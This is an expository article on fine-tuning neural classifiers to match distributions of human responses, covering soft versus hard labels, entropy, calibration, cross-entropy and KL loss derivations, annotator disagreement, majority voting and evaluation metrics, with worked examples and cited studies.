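# Fine-tuning neural classifiers to reproduce distributions of human responses

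## Classifiers, labels and human disagreement

A neural classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed set of classes. It learns from labeled examples, which usually have one label each. But people who look at the same example often disagree, and a single label doesn't show how many of them would have chosen another class. Some researchers in machine learning and the psychology of perception therefore train a working classifier further, until the probability it gives each class is close to how often people choose that class. They do this for a group of people or for one person at a time.

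Suppose 20 people look at a blurred photograph of a cat and choose between cat, dog and deer. Fourteen say cat, six say dog and nobody says deer. The response distribution, the share of people who choose each class for a given input, is (0.7, 0.3, 0).

### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes everything positive, and then divides by the total, so that the results add up to one:

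$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score of class *k* and $p_k$ its probability. Scores of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for deer become roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Only the gaps between scores matter: adding 5 to all three changes nothing. To give cat 0.7 and dog 0.3, the network needs a cat score about 0.85 above the dog score, with deer far below both. (Deer never gets exactly zero, because *e* to any power is positive, but it can get as close as one likes.)

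The scores depend on the network's weights, the many adjustable numbers inside it. In training, a program feeds the network an example, computes a number for the mismatch between the resulting probabilities and a target, called the loss, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. The program goes through the whole training set this way, usually many times. Because a large network can memorise its training examples, researchers measure its performance on examples kept out of training, in what is called a held-out test.

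The usual target is a hard label, which puts all probability on one class, such as (1, 0, 0) for the cat. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) point out in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* that the "true" class in image collections is either the most common human choice or a decision by whoever built the collection. A majority vote gives the blurred cat the same hard label as a sharp photograph that all 20 people call a cat. A soft label spreads probability over several classes, and the response distribution (0.7, 0.3, 0) can serve as one.

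Twenty answers per photograph cost about 20 times as much as one. This is a large part of the appeal of fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network further, often on a much smaller set of examples. The network learns what cats look like from cheap hard labels, and the expensive human responses are needed only to adjust it. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used handwritten digits, some of which one person reads as a 3 and another as a 5. They fine-tuned networks on the pooled answers of 246 people (group-level fine-tuning) and also on the answers of single participants (individual-level fine-tuning).

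### Entropy and calibration

Entropy is a number for how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

A class with probability zero adds nothing to the sum. If one class has all the probability, entropy is 0. For (0.7, 0.3, 0), with natural logarithms, the cat term is 0.25 and the dog term is 0.36, so entropy is 0.61. An even split between cat and dog would give 0.69, and an even split over all three classes would give 1.10, the maximum for three classes. Entropy does not depend on which class has which probability. It would still be 0.61 if 14 people had said dog and six had said cat, so a classifier can match human entropy on every photograph even if it swaps the probabilities of cat and dog.

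A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, usually the frequencies of correct answers. For example, among all the photographs where it gives its top class a probability of 0.7, that class should be correct for 70%. A single photograph can't show this, because the top class is either correct or not. A classifier can also be calibrated to human choices, which means that people answer "cat" 70% of the time where it gives cat a probability of 0.7. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) uses "calibration" in roughly this second sense, for a match between the model's output distribution and the human one.

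A classifier can pass one of these checks and fail the other. Suppose 100 photographs like the blurred one all show cats, and people split 14 to 6 between cat and dog on each. A classifier that gives every photograph 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog reproduces the human answers, but judged against the correct answers it is badly underconfident, because it is right every time at 70% confidence. Calling a classifier "well calibrated" therefore means little without specifying which of the two it was compared with. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) credits Baan and colleagues with identifying the general problem, that conventional calibration conflates a model's confidence with the variation in human labels.

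### Why people disagree

The photograph may not contain enough information to settle the matter. The duck-rabbit, a nineteenth-century drawing that can be seen as either animal, is a well-known example of an ambiguous input. Wiseman and Watt (2025), in *Do ambiguous images provide psychological insights?*, showed it to 300 people online, of whom 213 reported seeing a duck first, 85 a rabbit and two neither. The split of 71% to 28% is almost the same as for the blurred cat. But each person answered only once, so the counts don't show whether those 213 people habitually see the duck first, or whether everybody leans towards the duck and some happened to see the rabbit that day.

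People have stable habits of this kind. In *Spatial Heterogeneity in Bistable Figure-Ground Perception*, Finlayson, Neacsu and Schwarzkopf (2020) showed 14 observers pictures that can be seen as a vase or as two faces. They flashed the pictures at 18 places on a screen, in three sessions on different days. Some observers mostly reported faces and others mostly vases. Each observer was also more likely to report faces at particular places on the screen. This pattern was similar in later sessions (the average correlation between the first two sessions was 0.77), but the patterns of different observers had nothing in common.

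Medical training doesn't remove such habits. Wang, Manassi and colleagues (2022), in *Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images*, asked radiologists to match simulated tumours overlaid on real mammograms. They split each radiologist's trials in half and compared the errors for each tumour shape. The errors correlated at 0.37 within a radiologist and 0.22 between radiologists. The correlation between radiologists suggests that some shapes mislead different people in similar ways.

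The same person may also answer differently on another occasion. Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues (2026), in *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, put 15 slides from the first day of a course for pathologists into the second day's test under new identifiers. The pathologists had to judge whether the percentage of tumour cells stained for PD-L1 reached a cutoff. Over 4,441 repeated readings, they reversed 4.1% of their judgements at the 1% cutoff and 8.6% at the 50% cutoff. The test set had a high proportion of cases near the cutoffs, so reversals would probably be less common on routine slides.

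People also make slips, such as pressing "dog" after clearly seeing a cat, or answering when they weren't looking at the image. Psychologists call these lapses. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* describes them as errors that occur at a constant rate however strong the evidence, so they appear even on the clearest images. In the experiments of *Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference*, people's first judgement of an orientation contradicted their estimate moments later on about 4% of trials, which lapses and imprecise movements were enough to explain.

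*Psychophysical measurements in children* notes that nobody can identify a slip from the answers alone. But experimenters can mix in catch trials with an obvious answer and count how often people get them wrong. Such checks can exclude many participants. Wei and colleagues dropped 154 of their original 400 because of them.

A pooled count combines stable differences between people, random variation in each person's answers, and slips. Suppose 14 people in a group of 20 always see a cat in the blurred photograph and the other six always see a dog. In a second group of 20, each person answers at random, saying cat 70% of the time and dog 30%. Both groups produce about (0.7, 0.3, 0) for cat, dog and deer. If everyone were asked again, the whole first group would repeat their answers, but only about 12 people in the second would (the chance of a repeat is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). With only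 one answer per person to one photograph, we can't distinguish the two groups. Slips could also have occurred even though nobody answered deer. If 6% of answers were random presses among the three buttons, deer would receive 2% of answers on average, and a batch of 20 answers would still contain no deer about two times in three.

Repeated answers from several people to many items make it possible to partly separate the sources of error in labels. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) models the error in a label as the sum of the item's difficulty, the stable tendency of the annotator (the person who labels it), and noise that changes from one occasion to the next. The noise includes both slips and genuine indecision. An extended version of the model also allows each annotator to have a stable personal view of the right answer.

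They applied this to 500 pairs of sentences that four annotators had labelled and then judged again two months later. When any departure from the consensus counted as an error, errors varied most between items, with standard deviations on a log-odds scale of 0.74 for items, 0.30 for annotators and 0.22 for occasions. When only a label that its own author later rejected counted as an error, the standard deviations were 0.05 for items and 1.19 for annotators. Four annotators are very few for estimating variation between people, but the reversal is large. How much of the disagreement lies in the items and how much in the people depends on what counts as the right answer.

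Vague instructions can also cause disagreement. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes them from inputs that lack the necessary information. If some of the 20 people thought they were being asked what the blur most resembles, and others what animal was probably there, a clearer question would reduce the disagreement with no change to the photograph. Some questions may have no shared right answer. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) cites work by Sandri and colleagues in which subjectivity was the main source of disagreement about offensive language.

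### From noise to information

For a long time, the standard response to disagreement among annotators was to remove it, by majority vote or a more sophisticated method. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, which Chew and colleagues consider seminal, estimates the true labels and each annotator's reliability together, but still aims to recover one true answer per item. Much of the opposition to removing disagreement came from language research. According to *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Plank and colleagues argued in 2014 that annotators' disagreements about parts of speech are systematic and have linguistic reasons.

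Lalor, Wu and Yu (2017), in *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference*, say they were the first to fine-tune a deep network for a language task on soft labels from a crowd. The network had to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). In one pair, the first sentence describes a boy laughing as he reaches for a balloon, and the second has him playing with it. The official label is that the first implies the second. About 66% of 1,000 crowd workers agreed, 32% chose neutral and 3% saw a contradiction. Two other pairs are both officially contradictions, but workers disagreed more about one than the other (entropies of 0.84 and 0.46), which hard labels don't show.

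They had such counts for only 180 pairs, about 0.03% of the training set. They used these to adjust three networks: a plain recurrent one (LSTM), one with an added memory (NSE) and a stronger system (ESIM). Some runs used the soft labels after every pass through the ordinary data, others in alternating blocks of passes, and they tried each schedule with two loss functions. To match the labelling effort, they also trained each network with 180,000 additional pairs that had one label each.

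| Test accuracy (%) | LSTM | NSE | ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.7 | 84.6 | 87.7 |
| With 180,000 additional pairs | 76.9 | 84.8 | 87.1 |
| Best of four soft-label variants | 77.4 | 85.1 | 87.9 |

The gains are small, and the bottom row flatters them, because it picks the best variant for each network by its test result. Five of the twelve combinations of network and variant ended below ordinary training. In a further check, Lalor and colleagues drew 20 of the crowd workers at random, retrained the LSTM on their answers alone, and did this ten times. Accuracy averaged 76.9% with a standard deviation of 0.3, so differences of a few tenths of a point deserve little weight. (The same check has a cheerful side for anyone with a budget: 20 answers per pair did as well as 1,000.)

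All these figures measure accuracy against the official labels. The experiment used disagreement to improve single answers and didn't test whether the networks' probabilities had come to resemble the crowd's. Two years later, Peterson and colleagues introduced a separate benchmark for how closely classifiers match people, CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human answers for each of 10,000 small photographs.

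Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, take the strong position that where annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct target and not a noisy estimate of one. Applying this depends on deciding which disagreements are legitimate, since any real count also contains slips. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not classify variation as noise or signal in advance, and this caution seems right for the blurred cat. The six people who mislabeled the cat were wrong, but their mistake is evidence of how hard the photograph is to read.

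Whichever target is considered correct, training a classifier towards human response proportions may make it more or less accurate, more or less confident, and prone to different mistakes. A source test measures these changes on held-out data from the experiment that supplied the training responses. An external test uses a different experiment, perhaps with other images, other people or another question. There is some reason to expect mixed results on external tests, because a classifier that fits pooled responses fits all the causes of disagreement together, and some may not recur in a new experiment. Blur is a property of the photograph, so another 20 people will probably struggle with it too. Habits particular to the original 20 people would not carry over to a new group, and slips may depend on the button layout and on how bored the participants were.

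## Turning human responses into training targets and a loss

Before fine-tuning a classifier on human responses, an experimenter has to decide what to ask people. The format of the question determines how much of their uncertainty the target captures, and no loss function can recover uncertainty that the responses didn't record.

### What to ask

Most often, as for CIFAR-10H, many people each pick one class, and the distribution of their choices becomes the target. This is quick and doesn't require annotators to think about probabilities, but a forced choice hides their doubt. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) gives an extreme example in which every annotator is 51% sure of one class and 49% sure of another. They all choose the first, so the target is a hard label.

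People can instead tick every class that they consider possible. Suppose all 20 viewers of the blurred photograph think it could be a cat or a dog, and 14 of them press "cat" when they have to choose. Their choices give (0.7, 0.3, 0), but so would the choices of a group in which 14 people are certain it is a cat and six are certain it is a dog. With ticks, the undecided group gives 100% for cat and 100% for dog, while the certain group gives 70% and 30%. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), a paper on checking automated raters against human ones, contains a theorem stating roughly that reducing a set of acceptable answers to one forced choice loses information even when raters make no errors.

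Ticks don't fit a softmax output directly, because 100% and 100% add up to more than one. The experimenter can divide by the total, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) here, or give each class its own yes-or-no probability. (Some schemes go through the classes one by one and also accept "unsure".)

Collins and colleagues asked people for probabilities directly. They recruited 248 people in the United States and showed them 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, the ten-class dataset on which CIFAR-10H is based. They chose most of these photographs because the CIFAR-10H annotators had disagreed about them. For each photograph, participants named the most probable class and gave it a probability from 0 to 100. They could add a second class with its own probability, and they ticked any classes they thought the photograph definitely didn't show.

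Such an answer often leaves some probability unassigned. If someone gives truck 70% and automobile 20%, 10% remains for the other eight classes. Collins and colleagues spread the remainder evenly over the classes that the person had not ruled out, so if the person ruled out five, the other three got 3.3% each. They then averaged the distributions of about six people per photograph. The entropies of these averages correlated at 0.60 with the entropies of the distributions from CIFAR-10H, which had about 51 people per photograph.

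To compare the labels, they trained three types of network from scratch on 7,000 photographs, with five runs per type. Only 900 photographs had labels that varied between conditions; the other 6,100 always had hard labels. The table gives the cross-entropy (the loss derived below; lower is better) on 3,000 held-out photographs with CIFAR-10H answers.

| Labels for the 900 photographs | People per photograph | Cross-entropy |
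|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | – | 2.03 |
| Equal probability for every class | – | 1.60 |
| Stated probabilities | about 6 | 1.37 |
| Single choices | about 51 | 1.33 |

Labels from six people who stated probabilities were about as useful as labels from 51 people who made one choice each. But the labels in the row with equal probabilities, which contain no information about what is in the photograph, still achieved about 60% of the improvement that CIFAR-10H gave over hard labels. Much of the benefit of either method therefore apparently came from no longer training the networks to be certain about difficult photographs.

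Collecting stated probabilities from six people can also take longer than collecting single choices from 51. Stating probabilities took a median of 32 seconds per photograph and a single choice took about 1.8, so the totals are about 192 and 92 seconds per photograph. Asking for probabilities makes more sense where annotators are scarce, as in medicine. With one annotator per photograph, training on stated probabilities gave a loss of 12.6 on images altered to mislead the network, compared with 19.2 for single choices.

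It is also unclear whether the probabilities that people typed in helped enough to justify collecting them. In one test, Collins and colleagues kept only the two classes that each person had named and gave them equal probability. Cross-entropy was 1.30, against 1.28 with the full answers, and each figure has an uncertainty of about 0.06. They conclude that stated probabilities help. Most of their other comparisons also favor stated probabilities, but the intervals overlap in all of them.

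Asking for even more detail can make the targets worse. In *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022) gave people ten sliders per photograph, one for each class, and collected over 500,000 slider settings. They also made reduced labels that kept only the two, three or four highest sliders for most photographs. On 50,000 other CIFAR-10 photographs, networks trained with two classes per label reached a cross-entropy of 0.46, compared with 0.76 for those trained with all ten. On a collection that differed more from the training photographs, four classes did best, at 1.47, compared with 1.57 for two and 1.60 for ten. Perhaps people rarely leave a slider at exactly zero, which would put a little probability on classes they would never choose.

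Stated probabilities also contain errors of judgement, since two people who are equally confident may state 70% and 90%. In *Learning with Confidence*, de Vries and Thierens (2024) simulated two overlapping clouds of points and estimated the centre of one. Exact class probabilities gave better estimates than hard labels at every sample size. They then added random errors to the probabilities (with a standard deviation of 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1) but none to the hard labels. The noisy probabilities still gave better estimates in small samples, but the hard labels gave better ones beyond about 50 points.

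The cut-off is probably responsible. It shifts extreme probabilities towards the middle on average, and this kind of systematic error doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Human overconfidence is also a systematic error. Still, when de Vries and Thierens simulated four forms of miscalibration that psychologists have documented in people, methods using soft labels did better than those using hard labels in most settings.

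### Six answers or fifty

A share of answers is only an estimate of what the wider population would say. If 70% of all possible viewers would call the blurred photograph a cat, the share in a random sample of *n* people has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{n}}$$

This is 0.19 for six people and 0.06 for 50. Small samples also distort the target in ways that a standard error doesn't show:

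| | 6 people | 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the cat share | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Chance that "cat" doesn't win outright | 26% | 0.2% |
| Chance that everyone says "cat" | 12% | almost none |
| Chance that nobody picks a class that 5% of people would choose | 74% | 8% |

With six answers per photograph, about one photograph in eight of this kind gets a hard label by chance, although nearly a third of people would disagree with that label. Six is a realistic number, since Wei and colleagues had 116,715 answers for 19,943 images of digits, just under six per image.

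Training can tolerate more of this noise than the table suggests. The errors go in different directions on different photographs, so a network that treats similar photographs alike effectively averages their targets. With a thousand similar photographs and six answers for each, it averages over 6,000 answers. The averaging fails when the network memorises individual targets, because it then also learns the noise in each small sample.

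The number of answers needed depends on what the classifier is for. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) took sentence pairs with 100 answers each, built targets from random subsets of 3 to 100 answers, and fine-tuned a language model on each version. With about ten answers per pair, the match between the model's distributions and the human ones improved 87% to 95% as much as it did with 100. Getting the model's entropy to follow human entropy from pair to pair took 20 to 50 answers per pair. Kohli's explanation is that a few answers are enough to establish the share of the most popular class, while entropy also depends on the rarer ones. Entropy calculated from few answers is also too low on average. Kohli expects the difference between the two measures to appear on other tasks, though not these exact numbers.

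### From the target to the loss

Write $q$ for the target and $p$ for the network's probabilities. One way to judge the network is by how probable it makes the answers that people gave. For 14 cats and six dogs, in the order in which people gave them, that probability is $p_{cat}^{14} \times p_{dog}^{6}$. Taking the negative logarithm and dividing by 20 answers gives $-0.7 \log p_{cat} - 0.3 \log p_{dog}$. For any number of classes, this is the cross-entropy:

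$$H(q,p) = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

Lowering the cross-entropy means making the recorded answers more probable. With a hard label, the cross-entropy has only one term, the negative logarithm of the probability of the labelled class.

Adding and subtracting $\sum_k q_k \log q_k$ splits the cross-entropy into two parts:

$$H(q,p) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

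The first part is the entropy of the target, which training can't change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the network's distribution is from the target. It can't be negative. Since $\log x \le x - 1$ for every positive $x$,

$$-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_k q_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k} \le \sum_k q_k\left(\frac{p_k}{q_k} - 1\right) \le 0$$

where the sums run over the classes with $q_k$ above zero. Both sides are equal only if $p$ and $q$ are the same in every class. The response distribution is therefore the only minimum of the loss.

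Suppose a network trained on hard labels gives the blurred photograph p = (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) for cat, dog and deer, and the target is q = (0.7, 0.3, 0). The cat term of the loss is 0.04 and the dog term is 0.97, so the total is about 1.00. Of this, 0.61 is the entropy of the answers and would remain even if the network matched people perfectly, so training can remove only the other 0.39. On a photograph that everyone calls a cat, the same loss of 0.61 would mean that the network gave cat a probability of only 0.54.

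Some researchers, including Kohli, train with the KL divergence instead. This doesn't affect the weights, because the two losses differ by a constant. The order of $q$ and $p$ does matter, because the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, is infinite whenever the network gives any probability to a class that nobody chose.

### From the loss to the weights

Training also needs the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each score changes. The logarithm of a softmax probability is $\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Putting this into the cross-entropy, and using the fact that the target adds up to one, gives

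$$H(q,p) = -\sum_k q_k z_k + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $z_k$ is $-q_k$. The derivative of the second is $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_k$ again. So

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = p_k - q_k$$

| | Cat | Dog | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, *p* | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Response distribution, *q* | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Gradient, response distribution | 0.25 | −0.26 | 0.01 |
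| Gradient, hard label "cat" | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Training moves each score in the direction opposite to its gradient. This lowers the cat score and raises the dog score when the target is the response distribution, but does the reverse when the target is the hard label, even though the network is already more certain than people are. The hard-label gradient shrinks as the cat's probability approaches one but never reaches zero, because a probability of exactly one would require an infinite gap between the scores.

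If the training program could change the scores directly, subtracting the soft-label gradient once would turn the probabilities into roughly (0.92, 0.06, 0.01) and reduce the loss from 1.00 to 0.88. In practice it can change only the weights. It uses the chain rule to work out how much each weight affects each score, and changes a weight $w$ by

$$\Delta w = -\eta \sum_k (p_k - q_k)\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial w}$$

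where $\eta$ is a small number called the learning rate. It usually averages these changes over a batch of, say, 128 photographs. A weight that helps the network recognise blur can therefore move in the same direction for many photographs at once, and this is how a network can learn something about photographs outside the training set.

### Drawing one answer at a time

A program that accepts only hard labels can still train towards a response distribution by drawing a label at random at each step, with the probabilities in *q*. For the blurred photograph, the label is "cat" 70% of the time, which gives the gradient (−0.05, 0.04, 0.01), and "dog" 30% of the time, which gives (0.95, −0.96, 0.01). The weighted average of these gradients is (0.25, −0.26, 0.01), the same as the soft-label gradient.

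Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that this holds for any target and calculate how much noise the sampling adds. If $e_y$ is the hard label for the drawn class, the average squared length of the gradient on the scores is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|p - e_y\|^2 = \|p - q\|^2 + 1 - \|q\|^2$$

In the example, the soft-label gradient has a squared length of 0.13, and sampling adds 0.42. This added noise equals the chance that two randomly drawn answers to the photograph differ. It does not depend on the network, so it stays at 0.42 even when the network already matches people's answers and the soft-label gradient is zero. It is zero for a photograph on which everyone agrees, so the noise comes mainly from disputed photographs. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh measured the noise in the last layer of a trained network, its correlation with the entropy of people's answers was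 0.94.

They also describe a version that shuffles the 14 "cat" and six "dog" answers once and uses the next answer on each pass through the data, so that after 20 passes the network has trained on every answer exactly once. With complete response distributions, sampled and soft labels gave about the same results in their experiments. But the expected gradients are equal only if a new label is drawn each time a photograph is used. Drawing one label per photograph at the start and keeping it would produce noisy hard labels.

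### Weighting, old data and layers

Photographs often have different numbers of answers, so the experimenter has to choose whether to weight each photograph or each answer equally. Weighting answers equally means multiplying each photograph's cross-entropy by its number of answers, so a photograph with 50 answers gets about eight times the weight of one with six. This is the natural choice if the aim is to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, and it gives less influence to targets based on only a few people's answers. But if the experimenter collected extra answers for ambiguous photographs, it also makes training concentrate on those. Weighting photographs equally may then be better if the classifier will mostly see clear images.

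Weights also offer another way to train on soft labels with a program that takes only hard labels. One copy of the blurred photograph labeled "cat" with weight 0.7 and another labeled "dog" with weight 0.3 together produce exactly the soft-label loss. De Vries and Thierens describe earlier work that duplicated and weighted examples this way.

Fine-tuning on unusual images can make a network worse at what it could do before (catastrophic forgetting). Mixing in the original data is a common precaution. For group-level fine-tuning, Wei and colleagues combined their ambiguous digits with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in equal parts. For individual-level fine-tuning, they mixed one person's responses, the group's responses and MNIST in a 2:1:1 ratio. Accuracy on MNIST stayed almost the same for their main networks, but one of the five classifier types they tried lost accuracy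 after group-level fine-tuning.

The precaution causes a problem when some old and new images are similar. Suppose the original collection contains photographs much like the blurred cat, all with the hard label "cat". The new images have the target (0.7, 0.3, 0), and training uses both kinds equally often. If the network can't distinguish them, the loss is lowest at the average of their targets, (0.85, 0.15, 0). Training on both sets of targets therefore makes the network more confident than people are.

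Fine-tuning can change every layer of the network or only some. The simplest option is to change only the last layer, which computes each class's score as a weighted sum of features. The gradient for the weight from feature *f* to class *k* is $(p_k - q_k)$ times the feature's value. This layer has relatively few weights, which limits memorisation when answers are scarce. But if the earlier layers produce the same features for the blurred cat and a sharp one, no change to the last layer can make the network less certain about only one of them. Tuning all layers can create a feature that distinguishes the two images, but it increases the risk of memorisation and forgetting.

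Published results don't settle whether it is better to fine-tune the language model itself or to train a small network on its fixed features. Kohli reports that Singh and colleagues used fixed features, and the correlation between the small network's entropy and human entropy was 0.28. Kohli fine-tuned the language model on sentence pairs from the same collection and reached 0.64. But Kohli's model had already learned the task from other data, so the difference can't be attributed to the number of layers tuned.

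### What a majority vote throws away

Some theoretical work tries to quantify what a hard label loses. Sucholutsky and colleagues count how many comparisons of the form "*x* is closer to *y* than to *z*" a set of labels implies. They assume that each class has a single centre in a hidden space. A hard label identifies the nearest centre, and a soft label gives probabilities that fall with distance, so it also ranks all the other centres. If *n* labels are spread evenly over *k* classes, the counts are

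$$T_{hard} = n(k-1) + n^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right), \qquad T_{soft} = \frac{kn(k+n-2)}{2}$$

With 100 classes and one example of each, hard labels give 19,800 comparisons (0.5% of all possible comparisons among the examples and centres) and soft labels give 990,000 (25%). As examples are added to a fixed number of classes, both percentages shrink at the same rate. Sucholutsky and colleagues conclude that soft labels matter most when there are few examples or many classes, and that hard labels are reasonable for very large collections. They reach a similar conclusion when they assume that a soft label costs *k* times as much as a hard one.

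These counts are for ideal soft labels. A response distribution with zeros doesn't rank the classes nobody chose, and about 77% of CIFAR-10H photographs have all their probability on two classes, according to Collins and colleagues. The correction for errors is also too small. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of comparisons is wrong, Sucholutsky and colleagues multiply the count by $1 - \epsilon$. At an error rate of 50% the comparisons would be worthless, but the formula would still count half of them.

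Their results with small training sets agree with the prediction. With 80 examples per class, cross-entropy was 1.80 for hard labels and 1.67 for CIFAR-10H labels. With eight per class, it was 2.20 and 2.15. Hard labels softened by the same amount on every photograph, without using any human answers, reached 2.13 in the smaller set, so the advantage at that size can't depend on information about which photographs people found difficult.

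Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, consider majority votes specifically. In their basic model there are two classes, and *m* people label each of *n* examples. Each person answers independently, and the probability of a "yes" for an example with features *x* is

$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \cdot x}}$$

where $\theta$ is a list of weights shared by everyone. The direction of $\theta$ determines which examples are more likely to get a yes, and its length determines how quickly people's answers go from divided to unanimous. Cheng and colleagues fit this same formula in two ways, to all the answers (equivalent to using soft labels) and to one majority vote per example.

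Fitting to all the answers recovers both the direction and the length of $\theta$ as the number of examples grows. Fitting to majority votes recovers the direction but makes $\theta$ too long, by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of *m*, because the classifier learns how often "yes" wins the vote. If 70% of people say yes to an example, "yes" wins 84% of votes among five people and 97% of votes among 21. Adding annotators therefore makes the votes more reliable but the classifier more overconfident about what a single person would answer.

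Majority votes also make the direction less precise. Its variance falls in proportion to 1/*m* with all the answers and to 1/√*m* with majority votes (for features that follow a normal distribution). Going from 25 annotators to 100 therefore cuts the variance to a quarter with all the answers, but only to a half with majority votes. When many people vote, each clear example gets the same majority label whoever votes, so only the examples near an even split, about 1/√*m* of the total, still help to locate the boundary.

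Majority votes alone are also not enough to correct the overconfidence afterwards. Cheng and colleagues prove that classifiers with different lengths of $\theta$ can produce identical majority votes, so the votes don't determine the length unless one knows how many people voted and how their probabilities depend on the features.

With enough annotators, majority votes give a more precise direction than all the answers do when the formula is wrong, either because people's probabilities follow some other curve or because different people follow different curves. In these cases, the variance of the direction estimated from all the answers stops falling as annotators are added, though it still falls with more examples. With majority votes, the variance keeps falling as 1/√*m*, because a vote depends much less on the exact curve, as long as most people lean the right way. Majority votes still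 produce overconfident probabilities, so the more precise direction is of little use for reproducing a response distribution. Cheng and colleagues also show that estimating the curves from the data and then refitting with all the answers can restore the faster rate.

Majority votes also lose more when the task is easier. They lose little if most examples are close to an even split, but if most are easy, the votes can separate the training examples so cleanly that the fit has no finite solution.

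All versions of the model make the strong assumption that everyone uses the same direction. People can differ in how reliable they are, but not in which features they use, as when one person looks at the ears and another at the tail. The theory doesn't cover stable differences of that kind, which are part of the reason for individual-level fine-tuning.

Cheng and colleagues tested the predictions on 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, with 39 answers each, and on CIFAR-10H, which they turned into ten yes-or-no tasks. They fitted only a final layer on top of fixed features from a trained network. The two methods hardly differed on the full CIFAR-10H dataset, because people agree about most of its photographs. Using all the answers gave fewer errors and better calibration on the bird photographs and on the 441 CIFAR-10H photographs with at most 90% agreement. Both measures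 compare the classifier with the annotators' answers, so they don't show which method better identified the true class.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, compare training on separate labels with training on the majority vote when the goal is to find the true class. They assume that each example has one correct label and that annotators make errors at fixed rates that depend only on the class. In their analysis, separate labels are better when error rates are high or annotators are few. With three annotators who are each wrong 40% of the time, the majority is wrong 35% of the time, so voting removes little noise. With nine annotators who are each wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2% of the time, and voting is better if there are enough examples.

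This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, who find that majority voting does the least harm on noisy tasks, but the two papers analyze different settings. Cheng and colleagues study large numbers of annotators whose answers become less certain near the boundary, while Wei, Zhu and colleagues compare worst-case guarantees for annotators who are equally unreliable on every example of a class. Under that second assumption, disagreement contains no information about the individual photograph, so majority voting loses nothing of value except the extra labels. The blurred cat violates this assumption, because people disagree about that photograph much more than about a sharp one.

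## Measuring agreement with people and agreement with the truth

A lower cross-entropy after fine-tuning means a classifier predicts people's answers better. Cross-entropy alone doesn't show whether the classifier became less overconfident or learned which animals people mix up. Researchers therefore also use several other measures, and a classifier can do well on one and badly on another.

### Scoring the probabilities

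Human-choice NLL (negative log-likelihood) is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each person's choice. For a single photograph, it equals the cross-entropy between the response distribution and the model's prediction. On the blurred cat, the overconfident network from the last section, which gave cat 0.95, scores 1.00, while a perfect match would score 0.61, the lowest possible value. This minimum depends on how much people disagree, so NLLs are comparable only on the same set of answers.

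The KL divergence is the human-choice NLL minus its lowest possible value, the entropy of people's answers, so a perfect match scores zero. But that entropy has to be estimated from the same answers, and with few answers the estimate is too low on average. Suppose people are truly split 50/50 between cat and dog, which has an entropy of 0.69. Six people will split three to three only 31% of the time, and every other result has a lower entropy, so the entropy calculated from six answers is 0.60 on average. A model that gives cat and dog exactly 0.5 each then has an average KL divergence of 0.09, although no model could do better. With 50 answers the error is only about 0.01. Human-choice NLL doesn't have this problem, because the model scores 0.69 however many people answer.

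NLL is very sensitive to slips, though. If someone presses "deer" by accident and the model gave deer a probability of 0.0001, that one answer adds 9.2 to the total, as much as 26 answers to which the model gave 0.7. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, avoids this problem and always lies between 0 and 1. For the overconfident network it is 0.26, the amount of probability that would have to move to other classes to match people.

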